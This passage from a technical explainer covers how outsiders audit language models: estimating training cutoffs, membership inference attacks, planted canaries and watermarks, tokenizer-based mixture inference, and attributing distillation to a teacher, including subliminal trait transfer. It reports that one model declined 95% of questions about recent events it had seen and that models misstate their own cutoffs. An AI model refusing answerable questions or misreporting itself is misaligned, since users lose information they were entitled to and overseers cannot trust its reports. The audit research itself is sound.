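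*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method, which used monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 to find the month whose versions a model predicted best. For models trained on the Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. But RedPajama, whose data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best predicted versions from 2019.

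The gap came from RedPajama's training data. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data dated from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues therefore distinguish the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which can differ between text sources within the same model.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used news instead in *LLMLagBench*, which lets them date models that give no probabilities. They asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable events from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. An algorithm then found the dates when the average score changed abruptly, counting a change only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty.

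| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

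Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before its measured break. Measured dates can be misleading too. Google states the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the smaller one's knowledge appears to end four months earlier, probably because it retains less about events that received little coverage. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse questions about recent events it saw in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last break.

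Correct answers are therefore better evidence of what a model was trained on than missing ones. If a model without a search tool reliably answers questions about an event, and the answers could not have been predicted, it must have learned from text written after the event. Failing to answer doesn't show that the model never saw such text, because it may have forgotten the text or learned not to answer.

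Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two breaks in one model may mark separate phases of training, such as pretraining up to early 2023 followed by a smaller update. Their own results cast doubt on this. The first break fell in February 2023 for 12 models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training with data from the same month. A change in the questions around that date, or in the web text that all these companies collect, would explain the coincidence better. Models with known training histories could help test these explanations. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* uses three families of models trained only on text from before fixed dates. If similar models with later cutoffs, trained in a single phase, also showed a break in February 2023, the break could not be a sign of separate phases.

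## Can it be shown that a model was trained on particular data?

An outsider usually can't prove that a model's pretraining data included a particular article or web page. A model that describes an event correctly must have learned about it from some text, but the answer doesn't show which one. The evidence is much stronger if the model saw the text several times, if the text's owner hid a random string in it before publishing it, or if the model reproduces a long passage word for word. Whole collections are easier to detect than single documents, and an investigator can sometimes estimate the mix of training data even when they can't prove anything about a single document.

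### Easy texts and hard texts

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that membership inference can reveal whether a commercial classifier learned from a given record. For a language model, the simplest test uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of $L$ tokens,

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

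where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss hints that the model has seen the text.

A model can easily predict some texts even if it was not trained on them. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Text | In the training data? | Loss in the tested model | Loss in a reference model | Difference |
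|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard licence notice | No | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Private letter A | Yes | 3.1 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| Private letter B | No | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Only letter A has a lower loss under the tested model than under the reference model, which has similar abilities and was trained on none of the three texts. The licence notice looks most like a training text on loss alone, but its loss is just as low under the reference model. Another correction, called Zlib after a compression program, needs less computation. It divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, since predictable text usually compresses well.

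The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) uses many reference models, some trained with the disputed text and some without it. It fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and compares how well each curve explains the tested model's loss. Suppose the models trained with the text have an average loss of 3.00 on it, the others average 3.05, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A loss of 2.98 for the tested model would be about 2.5 times as likely if it had been trained with the text as if it hadn't, which is weak evidence that it was. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies the need to retrain comparable models as the main obstacle to using such attacks routinely.

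### Near chance on pretraining data

Early results on large language models were poor. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. For the largest model, the AUC (here the probability that a seen text scores higher than an unseen one) was 0.513 using the loss alone and 0.558 with a reference model. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code.

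Pretraining typically uses each text about once, among billions of others, so one text has little effect on the model. The attacks worked better on models trained on their data several times. Unseen text also overlaps with training text. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in unseen scientific papers also appeared in the training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words of a training text, the attacks classified it as unseen with high confidence, even though the model had been trained on almost all of it.

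These attacks used little compute, so an attack that used more might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights and ran LiRA with 128 reference models. When each model was trained on its data once, in an amount suited to its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. In one experiment, half of the candidate texts were training texts, but 287 of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training texts were not. LiRA made these errors even with reference models that no outsider could afford to train for a large commercial model.

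Repeating the data raised the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

### Better results after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses less data and often repeats it, so it leaves a stronger trace. The table shows how many training texts recent attacks identify when they wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts.

| Data | Model and training | Training texts found | Tested by |
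|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia-6.9B, pretraining | 15.6% | Niu and colleagues |
| Synthetic web-style text | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuning, 10 passes | 15.2% | Niu and colleagues |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuning, 2 passes | 53.5% | Niu and colleagues |
| Wikipedia text | GPT-2, fine-tuning, 3 passes | 66.3% | Ilić and colleagues |

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) got the result for scientific papers by splitting each paper into eight passages and giving extra weight to those with the strongest signs of training. Averaging the passages found only 7.4% of the training papers, and a simple loss test found 4.2%. Even with the best figure, a publisher testing 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 were in the training data, would correctly flag about 156 and wrongly flag about 90.

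Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with its base model only where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, so the comparison reveals little. At the wrong guesses, the method adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities after fine-tuning and divides that sum by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that fine-tuning pushed the model towards this particular text. With false positives limited to 0.1% of unseen texts, the attack found 14.0% of the Wikipedia training texts.

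How a developer fine-tunes a model can matter more than the choice of attack. On news articles, the same method found 82.6% of the training texts when fine-tuning adjusted all of GPT-2's weights, but 1.5% when fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For Llama 2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

Some pretraining and mid-training data is also unusually easy to detect. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, which the old Zlib correction reached. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the more effective attacks averaged 0.88. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, since another set of mathematics problems appeared only 1.5 times on average and scored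 0.74, while ordinary web pages that appeared nine times scored 0.62. A mathematics test that leaked into the training data is therefore likely to be easier to detect than a blog post.

### How a date difference creates a false signal

Many studies reported better results than these because they compared old texts with new ones. Researchers often take articles published after a model's training data ends, which it can't have been trained on, and compare them with older articles that it probably was trained on.

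Suppose a model was trained on neither of two sets of news articles. The older articles have an average loss of 2.6, and the newer ones average 2.9 because they mention people and events that appear nowhere in the training data. Losses within each set have a standard deviation of 0.3. An investigator sets the threshold at about 2.41 so that only 5% of the newer articles fall below it. About 26% of the older articles also fall below it, so the actual false positive rate is about five times what the investigator believes.

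Collecting more articles makes the mistake look more convincing. With 100 articles in each set, a test comparing the average losses gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The difference is real, but the articles' dates caused it.

One way to catch this error is to try to separate the two sets without using the model. Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it did no better than chance on their matched texts. When they chose the seen texts without matching them, the attacks' AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the plain loss test's AUC rose by 0.29 and the Zlib test's fell by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one.

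### The argument that these tests cannot prove training

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better attacks will not solve the problem.

1. An owner who accuses a developer must show that the test rarely accuses innocent developers.
2. In the innocent case, the developer used the same training method and the same data, except for the disputed text.
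3. The false positive rate is the share of models trained this way that the test would still flag.
4. Outsiders can't produce such models, because they don't know the rest of the data or the method, and retraining a large model costs too much.
5. They must therefore estimate the rate in some other way, usually from the same model's behaviour on other unseen texts, and no such estimate is reliable.

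The last step needs the most defence. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model trained without the disputed text would still have a low loss on it half the time, because of randomness in training. Every other text left out of training has a high loss. The false positive rate measured on those other texts is therefore zero, even though the rate for the disputed text is 50%.

Comparing texts from just before the end of the training data with texts from just after it reduces the date problem, but few texts qualify. The developer may also have collected the source of these texts a year earlier, in which case none of the texts assumed to be in the training data were there.

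Niu and colleagues prove that comparison texts the model hasn't seen control the false positive rate if they are interchangeable with the disputed texts it hasn't seen. If the match is imperfect, the false positive rate rises by at most the size of the mismatch, measured as the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any outcome. A mismatch of 0.05 could raise a nominal rate of 1% to 6%. But an outsider can't measure the mismatch without already knowing which of the disputed texts the model hasn't seen. The guarantee also holds on average over texts, so it doesn't rule out a single odd text like the one in the 50% example.

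Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag examples that a model was not trained on but that resemble its training examples. They imagine an accused company showing a judge that the test fails on such examples. A language model, for instance, might be flagged for a disputed article when it was trained only on another article that quotes half of it.

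Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore seems right about proving that a commercial model was trained on a single ordinary text. It doesn't apply to a developer who can retrain the model without the text, and the tests are still useful for deciding which records to ask for. Courts can also reach a decision without the tests. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), the 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied on documents and the company's admissions.

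### Random strings planted in advance

An owner can avoid the problem by creating the randomness before publishing. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to the hidden code of an article. Later it measures the model's loss on that number and on 9,999 other random numbers that it could equally well have chosen. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it has the lowest loss of all is 1 in 10,000. In general, if $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of strings that the owner might have chosen and the test requires the real one to rank among the best $k$, then

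$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

The investigator only needs to know how the randomness arose, as in the permutation test on weights. The number must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

The guarantee covers only false accusations, so the test can still miss real training. A developer's cleaning software may delete hidden code, and a model that sees a string once may hardly learn it. Watermarking spreads the signal over much more text by slightly favouring a secret list of words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a signal when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. For a pretraining run as large as Instella-MoE's, 5% would be about 355 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published, so the method suits fine-tuning data better. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports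 a detection rate of 73.4% at a 1% false positive rate for a model with 7 billion weights when marks were injected at a rate of 10%.

### Withheld texts and whole collections

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts by comparing them with withheld texts from the same source. It can detect training by combining many weak signals. Niu and colleagues tested collections of scientific papers in which half the papers had been used for training. They detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. But when they tried to list the individual training papers, keeping the expected share of false entries to 10%, they found fewer than 10% of those papers. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also tests sets of texts, on the grounds that tests of single texts can't give rigorous evidence.

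The withheld texts have to be comparable to the texts being tested. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set for the medical records with long answers, the share of false entries rose above the 10% limit in collections with few training records. Unpublished drafts, which advocates of dataset inference have suggested using for comparison, are usually less polished than the final articles.

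Even a random choice may not be enough, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the novels, would still predict the Harry Potter version more easily. To measure the false positive rate properly, someone would have to replace the name everywhere on the web and retrain the model.

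This objection is strongest for famous works and weakest for records that nobody quotes. If a hospital had randomly divided its private records and shared only half of them, the other half would be a good comparison set, but a newspaper that has already published everything has no unpublished articles to use in this way.

### Word-for-word extraction

If a model continues the opening of an article with several paragraphs of the original, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts tried and $|\mathcal{U}|$ equally plausible continuations, the false positive rate is at most about $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$. If a passage has 20 places where the writer could have used any of ten words, there are 10²⁰ possible versions, and a million prompts would have a chance of about 10⁻¹⁴ of producing the right one by luck. Real continuations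 are not equally plausible, so the exact figure means little, but the true probability could be much higher and still be very small.

Extracting a passage from a model shows that the model was trained on it only if the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt doesn't contain it. Even then, extraction doesn't show where the text came from. If other sites copied a newspaper's article, the developer may never have visited the newspaper's site.

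Failure to extract a text from a model is almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tested extraction on the 713 training texts among the 1,000 that LiRA, a membership inference attack, ranked most likely to be training data. The easiest one to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Styles that reappear in a model's output

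An investigator who can't prove that a model saw a given page may still learn what kind of data it saw. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied seven public datasets whose makers all took pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive, but cleaned them in slightly different ways. A small language model trained as a classifier could tell which of three similarly cleaned datasets a text came from 74.8% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. When the choice was between two of them, the classifier scored 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

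The datasets differ in layout, vocabulary and subject matter. One dataset, for instance, often has blank lines between sentences because of the software that extracted its text. After Mansour and Heckel removed the layout from two datasets, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 72%, still well above chance.

These differences carry over into the text that trained models generate. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a different dataset, and had each one generate text from a single token. The classifier, which had been trained only on the original datasets, matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset. Its accuracy on the original texts was 89.76%.

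The same approach gives rough proportions when a model learned from a mixture. Mansour and Heckel tested two models trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, code and Wikipedia, and most of the estimates were close. The main error was in separating Common Crawl from C4, a dataset made from it. An investigator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of texts from source A as A, but also 20% of texts from source B. If it labels 48% of a model's output as A, then the true share $a$ satisfies $0.9a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.48$, which gives 40%.

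The classifier can choose only among the sources it was trained on, so it will assign text from any other source to one of them. Chat models are harder to study this way because they respond to a single-token prompt with a greeting or an offer of help.

### What a tokenizer's merge list shows

The order of a tokenizer's merges gives a separate estimate of the proportions in the data mixture, without any output from the model. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase and colleagues turn each merge into an inequality, because the chosen pair must be at least as common in the right mixture as every other pair available at that step.

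Suppose the text was a mixture of English and French, and sample texts give these invented frequencies per thousand pairs.

| Pair | In English | In French |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 25 |

The tokenizer merged A first, then B, then C. If $e$ is the English share, B's frequency in the mixture is $30e + 5(1-e)$. Since A came before B, B's frequency can't exceed A's, which is 20, so $e$ is at most 0.6. Since B came before C, B's frequency must be at least C's, which is $10e + 25(1-e)$, so $e$ is at least 0.5. These two comparisons place the English share between 50% and 60%, and a real tokenizer has many thousands of merges to compare. Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's was code.

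Mismatches between the tokenizer's data and the model's data can leave another trace. A string gets its own token if it was common in the tokenizer's data. If that token is rare in the model's training data, the model's weights for it stay poorly trained, and the model may be unable even to repeat it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted constantly in a forum devoted to counting. Early GPT models had a token for the name but behaved erratically when given it. This suggests that the tokenizer's data included Reddit pages that were largely missing from the models' training data.

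A tokenizer can also help date a model, because a model can't be older than the tokenizer it uses. A tokenizer with a single token for "Covid" almost certainly dates from after February 2020, when the disease got its name. A model that uses it could be years newer, especially if its developers borrowed the tokenizer.

### Reconstructing data from a change in weights

An investigator who has the weights of both a base model and its fine-tuned version can look for texts that would explain the change between them. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large public collection for such texts. For each candidate text, they calculate the direction in which training on it would push the base model's weights, then select a set of texts whose combined push best matches the actual change.

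They judged the result by training a new model on the selected texts. It sorted news stories by topic with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen texts and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method therefore recovered much of the benefit of the real data, even when none of the real training texts were in the collection. But different sets of texts can push the weights in nearly the same direction, so finding a text that fits the change doesn't show that the developer used it.

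## Can it be shown that a model learned from another model's outputs?

Sometimes it can, but the evidence is usually weaker than for descent. In tests with a short list of possible teachers, recent methods have nearly always picked the right one. They do much worse when the list includes other models that learned from the same teacher, and some give false matches when the true teacher isn't on it.

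A student model doesn't have to share any weights with its teacher, so the permutation test may find no link between them. The investigator then has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's outputs, or in how well the student predicts the teacher's text.

Candidate teachers also tend to resemble one another, because many developers train on the outputs of the same few models. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the OLMo 2 team fine-tuned on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that Dream-7B's instruction data came partly from GPT-4o and partly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chatbot answers are also widespread on the web, so a developer can train on them unknowingly, as Anthropic did when it scraped Claude 3's outputs into Claude 4's training data.

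A model calling itself by another model's name is weak evidence that it learned from that model's outputs. A model that introduces itself as ChatGPT may have been trained on answers its developers collected from ChatGPT, but it could also have picked up the phrase from transcripts on the web, or from a third model that had learned it there. A model giving its own name is also weak evidence that it didn't learn from a rival, since developers can easily filter the rival's name out of the data. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and both publicly complained of large-scale copying in February 2026, so they need stronger evidence than the name a model gives.

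### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The problem becomes easier if the investigator has a version of the student from before the suspected distillation. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ask which teacher best explains the change between the two versions. They give the same public questions to every candidate teacher, then measure how well the suspect $S$ and the earlier version $R$ predict each candidate's answers. For question $x_i$ and candidate $k$'s answer $y_i^{(k)}$, the score is

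$$f_{ik} = \ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)}),$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher. The figures below are invented.

| Candidate | Loss in the earlier version | Loss in the suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Suppose we suspect that a model learned from the outputs of either model A or model B. Training improved its predictions of B's answers much more than its predictions of A's, which suggests that it learned from B. It still predicts A's answers better than B's, but so did its earlier version, because A writes plain, predictable text.

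To test the score, Rawat and colleagues trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on about 1,000 mathematics answers each from one of three teachers. They kept the 19 students that improved. The score ranked the true teacher first among four candidates for all 19. The suspect's loss alone, without the earlier version, identified the right teacher for only two. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers.

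The score was less reliable when the teacher wrote the training answers under an unusual prompt that changed its style. An investigator who didn't know the prompt identified the teacher for two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's answers as examples raised this to three.

Rawat and colleagues also tested seven released models with a known teacher, DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek made six of them, and another group made the seventh. The method ranked R1 first among ten candidate teachers for all seven models, but it failed on all of them when the investigator had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning. Many closed models show users only a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders may be unable to test reliably whether a student learned from them. The provider has the full reasoning, but a student that learned from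 the summaries would not have been trained on it.

A similar comparison can show which parts of a distilled model's answer came from the teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated how probable each sentence was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a much higher probability than the original student did. If those two probabilities were close but the distilled model's was quite different, usually higher, they concluded that distillation had strengthened something the student could already do. In three distilled models, these two types made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the beginning of an answer, so openings may be the best place to look. However, the method works only when the teacher is known.

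### Teachers that may have taught each other

The score is harder to interpret when the candidates may have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with a preview version released in November 2024. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, ranked first among the candidates by a wide margin. Alibaba released QwQ-32B that March, so the timing would have allowed it to train the model on R1's outputs.

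For R1 itself, the top candidates included OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview. A second clue was that o1's text contains unusually many characters from outside the basic English set, and models that learn from o1 also learn to predict them. In four student models known to have learned from o1, replacing these characters with plain codes raised the loss, relative to an earlier version, by 0.057 to 0.073.

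The difference for R1 was 0.937, which is suspiciously large at about 13 times the largest of these. The reference model was the much smaller DeepSeek-MoE-16B, so the figure probably reflects many other changes between the two models as well. Gemma 3 12B, a control that Rawat and colleagues did not expect to have learned from o1, showed a difference of 0.037. One of the six authors works for OpenAI, which competes with DeepSeek.

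GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, gave the strangest result. The nearest available reference was the very old GPT-2 XL, and the highest-ranked teachers were R1 and the QwQ preview. This could mean that OpenAI trained on the outputs of Chinese models. But R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1, and OpenAI may also have used o1 to train GPT-OSS, in which case the models could resemble one another because they share a teacher. The low rank of o1 doesn't rule this out, because its reasoning is hidden. This is another example of equifinality, and Rawat and colleagues present all three of their cases as preliminary.

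### Naming the teacher from text alone

An investigator often has no earlier version of the suspect model, or has the wrong one. Suppose a company distils R1 into a model, and another group trains that model further and releases the result. Comparing the release with the distilled model shows only what the later training changed. When Jang and colleagues made this comparison for 12 such releases, the reference-based method identified R1 as the teacher for only three of them on each set of mathematics questions.

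The paper's method, SCOUT, uses only text from the suspect model and the candidate models. It replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, which removes most of the subject matter and keeps habits of phrasing. On mathematics problems, for example, Llama 3.3 writes numbered step headings, Qwen3-8B repeatedly writes phrases like "let me start", and GPT-OSS leaves out subjects and articles.

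SCOUT averages these counts into a profile for each candidate and measures the distance $\delta_i(S,k)$ between the suspect's answer to prompt $i$ and candidate $k$'s profile. Some candidates have such an ordinary style that most models are close to them. To correct for this, SCOUT uses the other candidates as controls:

$$Z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i(S,k) - \mu_i(k)}{\sigma_k}.$$

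Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $\mu_i(k)$ is the average distance between the other candidates' answers and $k$'s profile, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those distances. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest score. Suppose the suspect is 0.30 from A and 0.35 from B, while the other candidates average 0.32 from A and 0.47 from B, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.06. The scores are −0.4 for A and −2.0 for B, so SCOUT picks B even though the suspect is closer to A.

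SCOUT correctly picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12 releases, on two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of ordinary conversation. It did not pick R1 for the two base models from before distillation. The reference-based method, given the right earlier version, did equally well on mathematics but identified R1 for none of the releases on one conversation set and for four on the other. Only two of the 12 were later trained on more of R1's outputs, so in the other ten the style had lasted from the original distillation. But all 12 had the same teacher and came from just two distilled models, so they are less varied than 12 unrelated models would be.

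The result depends heavily on the list of candidate teachers. Jang and colleagues took seven models that had learned from R1 and, when testing each one, added the other six to the original ten candidates. SCOUT's correct answers fell from seven to one, while the reference-based method still got six right. A student can easily look more like its fellow students than like their teacher, especially if they started from similar base models. An outsider who sees only text may therefore be able to say that a model learned from R1 or from something trained on R1, but not which of the two.

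Training on a second teacher's responses can also hide the first teacher. Jang and colleagues took students of one teacher and trained them on 800 responses from another. SCOUT picked the new teacher in 16 of 36 runs after about 40 responses, and in all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment with 1,000 responses, they removed the new teacher from the list of candidates after this training. SCOUT then picked the original teacher in 6 of 18 runs, no better than guessing among the three remaining candidates.

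### When the true teacher is missing from the list

Both methods give no verdict if the gap between the first and second candidates is below a threshold, which the investigator sets using students with known teachers. The table shows the results with four candidates, and with the three left after the true teacher was removed. Each row covers 19 students tested straight after distillation.

| Test | Teacher on the list: correctly named | Teacher removed: another model wrongly named | Teacher removed, threshold set without that teacher's students |
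|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based, original experiment | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Reference-based, repeated by the SCOUT team | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| SCOUT, mathematics | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| SCOUT, conversation | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is closest to a real dispute, in which the investigator may have no other known students of the suspected teacher. The reference-based method performs poorly there because some teachers leave a much stronger signal than others. In the original experiment, it detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama 3.3's seven students. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students produces false matches among the others.

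SCOUT made no false matches on 19 students, which is encouraging, but that is too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the true rate of false matches were 15%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Jang and colleagues also didn't test whether SCOUT could withhold a verdict on the 12 models with later training, where it had to choose one of the ten candidates. And if SCOUT gives no verdict, a candidate may still have been the teacher at an earlier stage.

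### Using the provider's own logs

If a provider suspects a customer of training a model on its outputs, it may have a record of the questions that customer sent. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, use such a record to test whether a suspect model learned from one named teacher. They fine-tune 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning for random halves of the logged questions, and 50 more on reference answers to the questions. For each question, they calculate whether the suspect model's predictions of the teacher's reasoning are more like those of the first group or the second.

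Evidence from a single question separated the two groups barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.67, but combining the evidence from 500 questions separated them completely. The p-value depends on how many of the 50 models in the second group match the teacher at least as well as the suspect does, and its lowest possible value is $1/51$, just under 0.02. At the 0.02 level, the test identified every distilled suspect and flagged none of the others. It also identified suspects that had learned from paraphrased reasoning, though at a looser level of 0.05 because that experiment used only 20 comparison models per group.

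The test can rule out the named teacher, but its null hypothesis is narrow because the second group learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. The test might therefore wrongly link a suspect to the named teacher if the suspect had learned from a different teacher with a similar style, and the study doesn't include such a case. The main experiment used a single pairing, with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student's base, though a pairing within the Qwen family separated the two groups even more clearly. Chen and Du also assume that the suspect trained on the logged questions and that its developers used the same training procedure as the auditor. For the largest models, training 100 comparison models would be very expensive.

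### Marks that pass to the student

A provider need not rely on style if it plants a mark in its model beforehand. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) did this with mixture-of-experts models. A secret seed selects a random "green list" of tokens and three experts in the later layers. Light fine-tuning then makes those experts favour green tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find where the three experts are active, then tests whether green tokens follow those points more often than the unmarked model would predict.

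The mark passed to students that had no experts. The researchers used each marked teacher to continue 40,000 passages of web text, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. As a control, they did the same with unmarked versions of the teachers.

| Teacher | Marked teacher's own texts detected | Student's texts detected | Control student's texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 95.3% | 79.2% | 1.4% |
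| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 91.6% | 81.1% | 1.3% |

These controls are much better than those available for natural traces. The control students learned from nearly the same teacher as the marked students, on the same prompts, so a general similarity of style can't explain the difference. The rates are for single texts, and an investigator can collect more. If the results for ten texts were independent, the test would flag at least four of them more than 99% of the time for a marked student, and less than once in 100,000 times for a control student. In practice the results would not be fully independent, because every text is tested against the same green list.

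Across eight models, the mark lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average and made the text about 14% less predictable by a standard measure. Rewriting the marked teacher's texts with another model cut detection to 35% for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek. Paraphrasing the text before training on it would probably also weaken the mark in the student, though the study didn't test this. A mark in the student doesn't show how the teacher's text reached it, since marked answers could also spread across the web.

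### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Students can also acquire a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers use a hidden prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the prompt. Sometimes the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

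Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, a small change $u$ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J(x)$ describe how the model's outputs for input $x$ respond to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs shift by about $J(x)u$. If the student learns to match them by reducing the squared error, its first training step changes its weights by

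$$v = \eta \sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$u \cdot v = \eta \sum_x \lVert J(x)u \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

If a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, training on the teacher's outputs can't move it away from the teacher, and moves it closer if the trait affects those outputs at all. This is true whatever the inputs are about, so lists of numbers are enough. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because it responds differently to each weight change.

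Experiments mostly support this, but a shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teachers a preference for an animal and measured how much more often their students predicted its name than control students did. The medians below cover only the runs in which the student beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect.

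| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

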